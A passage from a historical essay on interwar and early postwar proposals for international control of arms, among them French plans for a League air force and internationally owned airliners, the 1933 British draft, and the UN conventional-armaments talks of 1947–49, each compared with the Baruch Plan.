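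Stanhope's point about motive was his best, but it overlooked Germany, the most important case. Germany was bound by the limits in the peace treaty, so it had every reason to submit false figures. But Germany had left the conference in 1933 and might not have joined the convention, which weakened the French case.

Italy took much the same position as Britain, and Japan objected both to inspection and to rules that treated state factories like private ones. Poland argued that supervision should rest on the responsibility of governments and exclude private witnesses and unofficial information. In the April text, these four governments proposed to strike out the articles on inspection and let the Commission ask for explanations instead.

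The committee adopted that text, with all its alternatives, on 13 April 1935 and sent it to governments for a second reading that never took place. Germany had announced conscription in March, during the talks. In June Stanhope suggested to the Americans that Britain might accept full publicity and inspection alongside limits on arms. The U.S. Department of State told Wilson not to compromise on essential points unless he had good reason to expect that everyone would then accept the treaty. In September the department gave up its delegation's separate offices in Geneva.

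### The two cases against the benchmark

| Question | Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Arms manufacture and trade, majority text of April 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | States | States and private firms, under national licence |
| Does control reach civilian industry? | Hardly; merchant ships could not be prepared for armament beyond stiffened decks | In part; civil aircraft and their engines come under the reporting rules |
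| What may inspectors do? | There are none; governments exchange notices | Visit every country yearly, question witnesses, examine weapons in factories; no access to weapons already with the forces |
| Can a veto block enforcement? | There is no enforcing body, and any party may leave on two years' notice | No veto over investigations, but the Commission can only recommend |
| Are all states bound? | Five powers, with unequal limits | All parties, on equal terms |

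The naval treaties were in force and bound the world's strongest navies, but they gave no power to any international body, so they were not international control in the strict sense. The 1935 draft met that definition but got only as far as the third step of the scale, an official proposal. Like Baruch's plan eleven years later, it called for inspection in the territory of the great powers and did not let them veto a decision to investigate. In 1935 the Soviet government supported on-site checks of arms factories, so its resistance to Baruch's plan in 1946 cannot have come from a fixed objection to foreign inspectors. Neither interwar scheme included international ownership.

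## Proposals to put aircraft under an international body, 1920–1945

Governments proposed international ownership for aircraft, but not for warships or arms factories. In February 1932 France asked the Disarmament Conference to give the League of Nations the heaviest bombers and to place large airliners under an international service. In November 1944 Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own and run all air services between countries. Neither plan came into force.

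### The bomber and the airliner

Air raids did limited damage in the First World War, but in the 1920s a group of writers argued that in the next war an attacker would ignore the enemy's armies and send hundreds or thousands of bombers against its cities. They expected the terrified population to force its government to surrender within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) describes how this theory of the "knock-out blow" spread in Britain after Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, set it out in *The Times* in March 1922.

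On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in a coalition government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", because fighters could not patrol so large a sky. The only defence he saw was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. Yet he did not ask for more bombers, and Holman points out that he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

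The proposals covered civil aviation because of "convertibility", the idea that an airliner could quickly become a bomber. France gave the fullest official statement of the argument in April 1932, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). France argued that anyone could turn a civil aircraft into a military one by arming it. If governments scrapped their bombers but kept their airlines, the country with the largest airline would have the strongest bomber force. If they only limited their bombers, each would worry about the growth of its neighbours' airlines and want a larger air force to match. Groves had seen the same possibility and urged Britain to subsidise its airlines so that they could supply a huge bomber fleet in wartime.

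A treaty could deal with the threat from airliners by keeping them all small, but that would hold back a useful form of transport. The French argued that international ownership would let airliners grow without threatening anyone. This was close to the reasoning of the American consultants in 1946, who wanted atomic power to develop but did not trust national governments with the dangerous plants.

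The argument was strongest around 1932, when large bombers and large airliners were similar machines. The German Junkers Ju 52, an airliner, also served as a bomber in the Spanish Civil War. By the 1940s specialised bombers carried loads, guns and bombsights that no converted airliner could match. Waqar Zaidi, who co-wrote the uniqueness claim, has also written a history of these schemes. In a chapter called *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), he argues that the British proposals reflected national enthusiasm for flying and pride in British air power as well as fear.

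### The French plan of February 1932

André Tardieu, the French war minister, announced his plan on 5 February 1932, before the conference had begun its general debate. The text, in the League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932), sorts aeroplanes by unladen weight. It leaves the limits for experts to set later, using x tons for civil aircraft and, for military aircraft, z as the lower limit and y as the upper. Seaplanes and airships had separate limits.

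| Aeroplane | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Civil, up to x tons | National owners |
| Civil, over x tons | An international air transport service under the League |
| Military, up to z tons | States, in all circumstances |
| Military, between z and y tons | Only states that promise to lend them to the League |
| Military, over y tons | The League's own air force |

States that already had bombers above the upper limit would transfer them to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise their command. Aircraft in the middle group would stay with national air forces under permanent League inspection, but states would have to make them available for joint action under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, which provided for sanctions against a member that went to war illegally. France proposed a similar rule for long-range heavy artillery, large submarines, and capital ships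 with guns over 8 inches or a displacement above 10,000 tons. It also proposed an international police force and offered to contribute a brigade, some light warships, and reconnaissance and fighter aircraft.

A state under air attack could take back the aircraft it had earmarked for the League if the attacker had broken new rules on bombing. These rules would forbid air raids more than a set distance behind the front line, except on air bases and long-range guns. The victim only had to notify the League. This addressed the fear that bombers would destroy cities while diplomats in Geneva debated, but it also meant that a government could reclaim its bombers simply by claiming that the attacker had broken the rules.

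The rules for airliners were stricter. States would forbid their citizens to build or use civil aircraft above the limit, except to fill orders for the international service or for approved lines to colonies. The League would have an exclusive and permanent right to requisition the service's aircraft. So the League too would benefit from convertibility, since it could add the airliners to its bomber force in a war.

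In April France proposed that International Air Transport Unions should "alone be allowed to own transport aircraft" above the limit. It preferred one Union for the whole world, but a large region such as Europe could have its own. Each Union would have an assembly of all its member states, a council and a managing committee. The Union would plan routes and choose aircraft, and could either keep ownership or pass it to international operating companies under its supervision. Governments would buy the existing airliners from their owners and hand them over as part of their entrance fee. The operating companies would recruit pilots and managers from all the member states in fair proportion.

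The factories and airfields would remain in national hands. The Unions would divide their orders among the member states' aircraft industries and use the states' airfields by agreement. This left a large gap in the scheme, because a government that turned against it would have international airliners on its territory and factories that could build more. The states would promise not to seize the aircraft, but the memorandum proposed no other safeguard. It was more open about the problem of classification, admitting that weight alone might not separate harmless aircraft from potential bombers and suggesting a limit on engine power as well.

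### Why France could not get agreement

Tardieu made the plan depend on a much stronger League. He wanted compulsory arbitration, an agreed definition of an aggressor, rapid decisions by whoever controlled the international force, and international supervision of arms agreements. No state would have to carry out its promises until every party had ratified the final treaty.

The historian Thomas Davies writes in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (2004) that the British government ignored the Tardieu plan, and that isolationist opinion in Britain and the United States ruled out further security commitments to France. Without those commitments, a League air force would have been, or at least looked like, a largely French instrument.

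Germany objected for a different reason. The Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having military aircraft, while Tardieu's plan would let its neighbours keep many of theirs. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the German delegation called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". In May 1932 Germany tried to have all military aviation classed as offensive, which would have made it subject to abolition or internationalisation. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the conference's Air Commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7.

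The men who devised the French plan may not have expected it to succeed. One of them, Louis Aubert, wrote privately in January 1932 that its central idea of common action against aggressors was "unreal" and only "real as a tactic" for winning over public opinion. Davies finds support in the French archives for the suspicion that they did not mean to disarm at all. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge American and Soviet motives in 1946 much the same way, so insincerity does not make the French plan a worse parallel to Baruch's.

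A centre-left government took office in June and produced a more conciliatory plan, which the war minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, presented in November. The League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932) called for a ban on all aerial bombing, the abolition of bombers and a European Air Transport Union. Only states in continental Europe would take on new duties to defend one another. The League Council would decide by majority vote whether to send help, so no single great power could block it. Greece accepted the plan "in all its parts", according to the League of Nations' *Thirty-First Meeting* (1933). Davies thinks the plan was sincere, since Paul-Boncour pressed on with it despite his generals' strong objections. But Germany had walked out of the conference in July, and by the time it returned Hitler was chancellor.

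Governments outside Europe also resisted international control of airlines. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, said in February 1933 that such control was neither feasible nor desirable in the United States because of the country's geographical position, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*. On 3 April Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared that international control or ownership of civil aviation raised "insuperable difficulties" outside Europe. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, later told the Commons that he knew of no other government that had opposed the idea outright, but that the rest had not agreed on it (Hansard (1934)).

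### The British draft of 1933

On 16 March 1933 Britain presented a complete draft treaty, usually called the MacDonald Plan after the prime minister. Its chapter on aircraft, in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), began by banning air raids "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain wanted the exception because the Royal Air Force bombed rebellious tribes in places such as Iraq. The Press Association's *Aerial Bombing* reports that when the conference gave the article a first reading in May, critics asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy these fruits of civilisation while people nearer the capital went without.

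The draft left the abolition of military aircraft for later study. A Permanent Disarmament Commission would look for the best way to abolish them completely, but only if governments first found an effective way to supervise civil aviation. If they could not, the Commission would work out the smallest number of aircraft each state needed.

In the meantime, the treaty would limit the number of military aeroplanes each state could have. By the end of its five-year term, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have up to 500 in service and 125 more in immediate reserve. Smaller powers would have lower ceilings, such as 150 for Belgium and 25 for Finland. Military aeroplanes other than troop-carriers and flying-boats could weigh no more than 3 tons unladen, and states would have to destroy any that were heavier. States not listed in the treaty's table of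 limits, including Germany, which officially had no military aeroplanes, would stay at the number they had on 1 January 1933.

Owners would keep their airliners. Governments would forbid designs with features meant for military fittings and would report the weight of every civil aircraft to the League. For larger aircraft, they would also report the purpose, usual route and home airfield. League representatives could examine any civil aircraft at any reasonable time. If they thought an aircraft broke the rules, its government would have to suspend or cancel the aircraft's licence pending further investigation.

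When an MP asked in 1935 whether Britain had ever proposed to internationalise civil aviation, Anthony Eden replied that its proposals concerned "supervision or international control of civil aviation, not internationalisation" (Hansard (1935)). In other words, Britain had proposed inspecting airlines, which would have done little about the danger the French had described. An inspector could find a hidden bomb rack, but even an airliner without one was a large aircraft that a government could arm when it chose.

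British ministers were also reluctant to burden the airlines. Three days before the draft appeared, Baldwin told the Commons that international control must not "prevent or hamper the fullest development of aviation" (Hansard (1933)). The Air Commission met for the last time on 17 March 1933, the day after Britain presented its draft (Hansard (1936)). As Simon told the Commons in 1934, no government had explicitly opposed abolishing military aviation. Supporting the idea committed them to little, because abolition had to wait for a scheme for supervising civil aviation, which nobody had worked out.

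Wider disputes over German armaments then ended the conference. France accepted most of the British draft on condition that supervision was tried for four years before France reduced its arms. Britain and the United States agreed in September 1933, and Germany left the conference for good on 14 October. Davies quotes British officials who called their country's plan "simply a demonstration for internal consumption". In June 1935 Eden declined to press for new talks on abolishing air forces, internationalising airlines and creating an air police (Hansard (1935)).

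### Private schemes for a League air force

Outside government, many people in Britain wanted the League to have its own air force. Holman recounts how the idea developed in stages. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, then representing South Africa at the League, proposed that members earmark aircraft from their national air forces to crush anyone who launched a sudden attack. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall proposed disbanding national air forces altogether. He thought a fairly small international force at a few well-chosen bases would then have no rival, and that no nation would try to resist it.

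The most persistent campaigner was David Davies, a wealthy philanthropist and former Liberal MP. His book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930) became the standard work on an international police force, and in 1932 he founded a society, the New Commonwealth, to promote one. He wanted the League to command a single force stronger than any possible enemy. It would stay out of countries' internal affairs and protect only the states that contributed to it. It would include armies and navies as well as aircraft, so that no country had to give up its large fleet while another kept its large army, but the society wrote almost entirely about aircraft.

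Philip Noel Baker, an academic and Labour politician, published the most influential detailed plan in 1934. The League would recruit, pay and equip about a thousand aircraft for Europe, at a cost of no more than £20 million a year, which he put at a fifth of what European states then spent on their air forces. The bases would be in smaller countries, perhaps Sweden, Spain or Greece, so that no great power could seize the aircraft and use them for aggression. The force would have fighters but no bombers. Noel Baker shared the general belief that fighters could not stop bombers, but he assumed that all national air forces would disband first. The force would then face only converted airliners, which he expected its fighters to outclass. If an aggressor kept bombing cities, he thought the League would mobilise the rest of the world's airliners to bomb that country's cities until it stopped.

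A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed control through ownership instead. A corporation called World Airways would own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world, and no more than a tenth of its staff could come from any one country. Post offices would sell its shares to the public. The corporation could not insure its property against war damage, so that ordinary shareholders would have a financial interest in preventing wars, even distant ones. Two-thirds of the participating governments, excluding any at war, could order the use of its aircraft against an aggressor.

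Critics objected to these plans for different reasons. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, doubted that any nation would let the League decide when it went to war, and argued that a European federation would have to come first. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, thought that an international force would arrive too late to stop a knock-out blow and could then only devastate the aggressor's population. She added that a state expecting the League to rule against it might strike first. Tom Wintringham, a communist, mocked the assumption that an international police force would be kindly, an assumption he thought came naturally only to people in comfortable suburbs. Supporters disagreed among themselves about whether the force should bomb anyone.

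The campaign won a good deal of support but did not change official policy. The League of Nations Union, a large pressure group, adopted a version of the proposal for an international air force in November 1934. Labour's manifesto for the 1935 election promised to propose abolishing all national air forces, controlling civil aviation internationally and creating an air police, but the party lost. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not take part. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, calculated that the international force would then need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force, so the League would have to win an arms race before it could police any country. After the Munich agreement of 1938 even Charlton called for faster British rearmament.

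### Dumbarton Oaks and Article 45

The Second World War revived interest in the idea, since the Allies would soon dominate the air and were planning an organisation to replace the League. In *Air Power for a United Nations*, Zaidi (2021) finds a mixed group of supporters. In the United States they included advocates of international law and a lobby that wanted work for the enlarged aircraft industry. In Britain, many hoped to police the world jointly with the Americans.

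The Allied powers drafted their outline for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in the late summer and autumn of 1944. The Soviet delegation suggested an international air force. The American and British delegations preferred that each country keep its own forces and make them available when needed, and their view prevailed.

Article 45 of the UN Charter requires members only to hold "national air-force contingents" immediately available for combined action. The aircraft, crews and bases would still belong to states. This resembles Cecil's proposal of 1922 much more than the League air force of Tardieu or Noel Baker. Zaidi nevertheless writes that the international air force entered the plan for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks and remains in the Charter. In *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021), a shorter account of the same history, he locates it in Article 45.

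Even these contingents were never formed, because the Charter left their size and type to later agreements between the Security Council and the member states. The Military Staff Committee, which represented the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, was to work out the principles. It reported in April 1947 with 25 of its 41 draft articles agreed. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to supply forces of the same strength and composition. The other four wanted contributions of comparable overall value, so that one country could send mostly aircraft and another mostly troops. The Soviet rule would have limited each member to the number of bombers that the member with the fewest to spare could supply, while the other rule might have produced a largely American air contingent.

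The five also disagreed about where to station the forces and how soon they should withdraw after an operation. The committee gave up in 1948, and no state has ever concluded one of these agreements. Holman blames the Cold War for the failure, and the arguments over bases and contributions support this view, since each side feared that the other would use the force to move its troops into new territory. The force would have had no power over the strongest states in any case, because each permanent member could veto its use.

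### International ownership of airlines at Chicago

On 1 November 1944, delegates from 54 states met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. In *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, Sand, Lyon and Pratt describe four competing proposals. The United States wanted an international body with real powers over technical matters but only an advisory role in economic ones. Britain wanted a body that could fix routes, frequencies and fares, and Canada wanted one that could license international airlines. Australia and New Zealand proposed that all international air services be internationally owned and operated.

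The Australian and New Zealand proposal had much in common with British Labour policy. In April 1944 the Labour Party had published "Wings for Peace", a plan for a powerful international organisation to manage air transport. Labour was then part of Churchill's coalition, but the plan was only party policy, and the British government did not propose international ownership at Chicago. Zaidi (2021), in a chapter also called *Wings for Peace*, argues that such plans served commercial as well as peaceful ends. The Americans had come out of the war with a large stock of transport aircraft, and a strong international authority would keep their airlines from spreading across the world.

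The conference rejected the Australian and New Zealand proposal for international ownership early on and spent most of its effort on the quarrel between Britain and the United States. The convention it adopted in December did almost the opposite of what they had proposed. Article 1 confirmed that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, and Article 6 requires scheduled foreign airlines to get permission before flying there. Article 77 allows states to set up joint or international airlines. The new International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) received technical tasks, such as setting standard rules for navigation, but no airline of its own.

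Article 4 of the Chicago Convention reflects an old worry from Geneva that civil aircraft could be put to military use. In it, the parties promise not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention's aims, but ICAO has no inspectors to search airliners for military fittings. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference, citing the invitations to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, so even a successful plan for international control would have left out one of the largest air powers.

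### Stassen's air force with atomic bombs

After Hiroshima, some Americans wanted to give the atomic bomb to an international air force. James Conant had considered the idea as early as May 1944. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) describes a note that Conant wrote by hand and kept to himself, in which he imagined an international commission holding an atomic arsenal in Canada, guarded by an air force and 10,000 men.

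In a speech in New York on 8 November 1945, Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped negotiate the UN Charter, proposed amending it to give the Security Council its own air force of five bomber squadrons and ten fighter squadrons. Its members would be volunteers, with no more than a fifth from any one country, and a tax on international travel would pay for them. The United States would supply five atomic bombs to each bomber squadron, 25 in all, and no country would make any more after that. A commission of scientists would inspect all countries, including the United States, for secret work on atomic weapons.

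Several newspapers praised Stassen for offering something concrete, but others saw difficulties. One reporter asked how the force could act if a permanent member of the Council used its veto. George Fielding Eliot, a military commentator, worried about giving some 5,000 airmen the power of life and death over everyone else, and asked, "Who is to guard these guardians?" The Truman administration rejected the plan. It had similar doubts about how the United Nations would use the bombs, and it also wanted to preserve the American monopoly.

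### How close these proposals came

The French and British plans of the 1930s covered both military and civil aircraft, while the plan that Australia and New Zealand presented in 1944 covered only civil aircraft. The first column of the table below combines the French proposals of February and April 1932.

| Question | French proposals, 1932 | British draft, 1933 | Australia and New Zealand, 1944 |
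|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | The League owns the heaviest bombers, and international bodies own large airliners; states keep lighter aircraft and all factories | States and private airlines | An international body owns and runs all international air services |
| Does control reach civilian industry? | Yes, through ownership of large airliners and a ban on building them for anyone else | Yes, through design rules, registration and inspection | Yes; civil aviation is its whole subject |
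| What may inspectors do? | Watch over the medium bombers that states keep; wider supervision is left for later | Examine any civil aircraft, and investigate suspected breaches if two-thirds of the Commission agree | No arms inspection |
| Can a veto block enforcement? | Left open; the November plan lets the League Council decide by majority | Not over investigations, but joint action against a war needs the consent of the great powers not party to the dispute | Not settled before the conference rejected the plan |
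| Are all states bound? | Yes, once every party has ratified | All parties, with unequal ceilings | All parties, on international routes |

The proposal at Chicago was official, and it called for international ownership more plainly than Baruch did for uranium mines. It does not contradict Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that no other "armaments" drew such proposals in the 1940s, because by 1944 an airliner was hardly an armament, and the governments at Chicago argued mainly about routes, fares and American competition. The claim would be false if it referred to technologies in general.

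Article 45 concerned a weapon and, unlike any atomic plan, became part of a treaty in force. But it left military aircraft with the states and did not limit their number. The Soviet suggestion at Dumbarton Oaks comes closer to being a precedent, since a great power officially raised the idea of an international force of military aircraft. That force would have given the United Nations a weapon without taking it away from any state. Labour's pamphlet and Stassen's speech were not official proposals, and the weapon Stassen wanted to take from states was the atomic bomb itself.

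The French proposals of 1932 are much harder to dismiss, and only their date keeps them from contradicting the claim. They were official, they reached deep into civilian industry, and they would have transferred both weapons and dual-use machines from the great powers to international bodies. They still fell short of the Baruch Plan, because France left the question of a veto open in its first version and never proposed international ownership of aircraft factories. A government that abandoned the French scheme could have started building bombers again in its own factories, whereas Baruch's Authority would have controlled the plants that made the material for bombs.

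## Conventional armaments at the United Nations, 1947–1950

While the Atomic Energy Commission dealt with the bomb, a second United Nations commission worked on conventional weapons. The Western governments wanted international inspectors to check a count of every country's troops and arms. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their forces by a third and ban atomic weapons. The talks produced no treaty, and neither side proposed that an international body own tanks, warships or the factories that made them.

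### One resolution, two commissions

The Soviet Union raised the subject in October 1946, when its foreign minister, Molotov, asked the General Assembly to call for a general reduction of armaments. Australia, Canada and the United States responded with their own texts, and on 4 December Molotov agreed to work from the American one. A sub-committee of twenty states then found wording that everyone could accept, as the committee's report shows (UN General Assembly, *Principles Governing the General Regulation and Reduction of Armaments*, 1946). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 14 December.

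The resolution called on the Security Council to work out practical measures for reducing armaments and armed forces. The measures had to bind all participants and cover the major weapons of modern war as well as the minor ones. Inspection and other safeguards would protect complying states against violations by others. The resolution also called for a ban on atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but stated that nothing in it altered the mandate of the Atomic Energy Commission.

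Each side could read this text as supporting its own policy. Soviet delegates pointed out that it dealt with all weapons together and set no conditions for reducing them. The Americans relied on the paragraph that protected the Atomic Energy Commission. The UN Security Council's *Draft Resolution Regarding the Implementation of the Resolution of the General Assembly* (1946), which came before the Council on 31 December, would have given first priority to international control of atomic energy and left everything else for later decision.

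On 13 February 1947 the UN Security Council set up a separate Commission for Conventional Armaments, made up of the Council's members. *Resolution 18 (1947)* gave the commission up to three months to propose reductions and safeguards, and excluded everything that fell to the Atomic Energy Commission. Ten members voted for the resolution and the Soviet Union abstained.

The three months ran out before the new commission had an approved plan of work. Under the plan that the Council accepted in July, the commission would first decide which weapons to deal with, then consider general principles, then safeguards, and only after these draft proposals for reductions. The Soviet delegation had wanted nearly the opposite order. Its plan began with the minimum forces that each country needed and dealt with the system of control in the ninth of ten points.

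### Defining weapons of mass destruction

The first item on the new commission's agenda was to determine which weapons it was responsible for. This was harder than it looked because the Atomic Energy Commission's mandate covered atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and nobody had defined the latter.

The United States proposed a definition of weapons of mass destruction, which the commission's working committee accepted in September 1947 and the full commission adopted on 12 August 1948, by eight votes to two. According to the English text in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the definition covers atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. All other weapons, from rifles to battleships, counted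 as conventional.

The definition sorted weapons by the harm they could do, which is a poor guide to how an international body might control them. It put poison gas and germ weapons in the same class as the atomic bomb, and so left them to a commission whose only detailed plan was for uranium and plutonium. It also classed heavy bombers as conventional weapons, separating them from the atomic bombs they carried.

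The Soviet delegation voted against the definition because it opposed separating atomic from conventional weapons. In the second report of the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments, *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), the delegation called the split artificial and predicted that it would lead to a dead end. The American delegate replied that the two problems differed in substance, because the process that releases atomic energy for peaceful use also makes the explosive for a bomb.

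### The American plan for inspectors

In December 1947 Dean Rusk, who headed the State Department office that dealt with the United Nations, asked for approval of an American position on safeguards. The paper he forwarded, dated 25 November, was the work of an interdepartmental committee, and its military members were recommending that the Secretary of Defense agree. As Rusk (1947), in *Safeguards Essential to the Regulation and Reduction of Conventional Armaments*, explained it, the system would work in four steps:

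1. Every state in the treaty would send regular reports on its forces and conventional arms to an international agency, which would publish them.
2. The agency would check the reports through an inspection corps. Each state would nominate candidates, and a governing board would choose the teams. No inspectors would work in their own country, and the make-up of the teams would change from time to time.
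3. The board would decide whether a state had broken the treaty. It would have the same members as the Security Council, but its decisions would not need unanimity. It would certify violations to the Council and to all the states in the treaty, and could recommend a response.
4. The Council would have the main responsibility for acting. If it failed to correct a violation, the other states would no longer be bound by the treaty and could act alone or together, within the limits of the UN Charter.

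Inspectors would have the right to enter a country, move freely within it and leave. The agency would give reasonable notice of routine visits, and the treaty would set out when it could make special ones. The host government would have to appoint a liaison officer to go with each team and make sure that local authorities and private individuals cooperated. The agency could give orders to a state only where the treaty allowed it.

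The American paper offered a good deal more than the draft arms convention of 1935, which had kept inspectors away from any weapon already delivered to the armed forces. The American paper contained no such exemption, but it promised access only to "the activities subject to inspection" and left the treaty to define them. It also called for inspection to burden economic and industrial life as little as possible. A government that did not want foreigners in its aircraft factories could still have kept them out when the detailed negotiations began.

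Unlike the Baruch Plan, the fourth step in Rusk's paper let the great powers keep their right to veto punishment. But if a state used the veto to protect itself, its rivals would be free to rearm. This could deter a violator only if the inspectors gave warning early enough for the others to catch up. The freedom to rearm would also be of little use to a small country with a much stronger neighbour. Since the paper did not distinguish between large and small violations, one unpunished offence by a minor state could in principle have released every state from the whole treaty.

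The internal paper required safeguards to be technically feasible, detect violations promptly and interfere as little as possible. The commission adopted the same three tests in August 1948.

### Six reasons for keeping atomic energy apart

A few months before Rusk's memorandum, the US State Department's *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons* told delegates to insist on treating atomic and conventional arms separately if the Soviet Union tried to combine them in the General Assembly. It cited the earlier resolutions and gave six further reasons: atomic energy was more urgent, unique, more important and more complex; the aim for atomic weapons was "elimination", while for conventional arms it was "regulation" and "reduction"; and mixing the two would confuse the issues.

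The claim that atomic energy was unique has the most technical content. The department argued that atomic control required an international authority that managed or owned all dangerous activities, from the raw material onwards, whereas wide powers of inspection might be enough for conventional arms. As it stands, this argument is partly circular, since the United States had itself proposed the ownership that supposedly made atomic energy unique. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's argument that peaceful plants also make bomb material is not circular.

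Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister, drew the same contrast in October 1949, in the UN Security Council's *451st Meeting* (1949). He asked for information about armies and conventional weapons that others could verify. He said that only international management of the plants handling dangerous quantities of atomic materials could prevent secret diversion, while inspection would apply to other stages, such as mining.

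Complexity is also a technical reason for having separate commissions, but a weaker one. The department conceded that conventional disarmament would involve "complexities of great magnitude", and argued only that thousands of technicians in every country already understood them. That was a reason to hire different experts, but they could have worked in two sub-committees of one commission.

Governments made a political choice to try to eliminate atomic weapons rather than regulate them, and the technical consequence was that control had to be much more reliable. If every country may keep thousands of tanks, fifty hidden ones change little, but if nobody may have atomic bombs, a state that hides a few has a monopoly. The department was therefore right that an authority owning the atomic plants raised different problems from a commission inspecting national arms. But the aim of elimination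 does not by itself lead to international ownership. The resolutions the department quoted also called for eliminating other weapons of mass destruction, yet the United States had no plan for international ownership of poison gas works.

Controlling atomic energy was urgent and important because the bomb was so destructive and a worldwide race to build it was likely. These were good reasons to deal with atomic energy first and to give it a separate body, but they did not show that a joint agreement on atomic and conventional weapons was impossible.

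The wish to keep the issues clear was openly tactical, and the department ranked it among its most important reasons. It feared that in a joint negotiation the Soviet Union would propose to eliminate atomic weapons under the looser controls suitable for conventional ones. This worry was partly technical, since inspection good enough for artillery might well miss a bomb. But the paper also discussed public opinion at some length. It considered whether the United States could gain by accepting a Soviet challenge to merge the talks, and concluded that this would put at risk "a clear record of Soviet negativism".

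In the same passage, the department said that it would be "entirely appropriate" to join the two problems if Soviet conduct showed that effective control of both would result. It therefore almost certainly did not think that physics ruled out a joint negotiation. Its technical reasons justify different methods of control for the two kinds of weapon, but the case for two commissions that never discussed each other's work depended much more on distrust of the Soviet Union and on how the record would look.

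At least one of the department's allies saw the subjects as related. Jean Chauvel, the French delegate, told the Security Council in 1949 that they were two aspects of the same matter, and that the Council could and must coordinate the two bodies.

### Confidence first, or disarmament first

On the day it adopted its definition, the commission also approved six general principles, based on a British draft, by nine votes to two. Under these principles, a system of reductions should initially include at least the states with large military resources, and eventually all states. Each state should keep only the forces needed to carry out its duties and protect its rights under the Charter. There should be international supervision and effective enforcement against violators.

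Under the most disputed principle, such a system could work only in an atmosphere of international confidence and security. The commission gave three examples of what this required: agreements by states to supply armed forces to the Security Council, effective control of atomic energy, and peace treaties between the wartime Allies and both Germany and Japan. The great powers had just given up on the first, and the Atomic Energy Commission had reported its deadlock in May. A government that took the principles literally could therefore postpone disarmament indefinitely.

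The Soviet and Ukrainian delegates called this a vicious circle, in which states would not disarm until they trusted one another and could not build trust while they were arming. They also pointed out, correctly, that the 1946 resolution had set no such conditions. The British delegate replied that governments could draw up plans at once and put them into effect when relations improved. Even limited early measures might then create enough confidence for larger ones. China's delegate thought that trust and disarmament had to advance together, and the French delegate did not want failure in one commission to hold up the other.

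These principles fit poorly with the American case for separation. The United States wanted atomic and conventional weapons discussed separately, but it also voted to make reductions in conventional arms wait for atomic control. The Soviet Union wanted them discussed together, with a ban on atomic weapons as the first measure.

The Soviet counter-proposals of 1947 and 1948 were broader than the majority's principles. They called for fewer military bases and for limits on military budgets, arms production and the fighting qualities of some weapons. One point covered civilian industry, requiring states to agree on measures against using factories and transport for military purposes beyond set limits. The Soviet delegation also wanted an international system of control as an integral part of the plan, but did not explain how this system would detect what a country's factories were making.

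### A cut of one third

The Soviet government took a simpler proposal to the General Assembly in September 1948. The five permanent members of the Security Council would reduce all their forces and armaments by a third within a year, and atomic weapons would be banned. A committee report to the Assembly records that a revised draft added an international control body, which would receive full official data on the five countries' forces.

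Equal percentage cuts would have left the largest army still the largest. Western governments believed that the Soviet Union had far more men under arms than they did, and the ban on atomic weapons would have removed the American bombs they relied on to offset this. It was also unclear what baseline the one-third cut would be measured from. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, later asked how anyone could begin to reduce arms without knowing which arms existed.

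Instead of the Soviet proposal, the Assembly adopted a text based on French and Belgian drafts on 19 November 1948, by 43 votes to 6. It asked the Commission for Conventional Armaments to start with proposals for an international body that would receive, check and publish full information on every member's forces and conventional arms. Yakov Malik, the Soviet delegate, complained in the UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1949) that the Assembly had replaced disarmament with a study "outside time and space". He said the United States was meanwhile increasing its direct military spending by 21.5 per cent in a year, to about 14.3 billion dollars. American delegates had cited their country's demobilisation after the war, but he answered that every country in the war had demobilised.

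In February 1949 Malik tried again, this time proposing a timetable. The five powers would submit full data on all their arms, including atomic weapons, by 31 March, and the commission would prepare a plan by 1 March 1950 to cut their arms by a third. An international body would supervise the cuts and the atomic ban. The Council's majority rejected the proposal. The Council then forwarded the Assembly's request for information to the commission, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining (UN Security Council's *Resolution 77 (1949)* (1949)).

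### The French census

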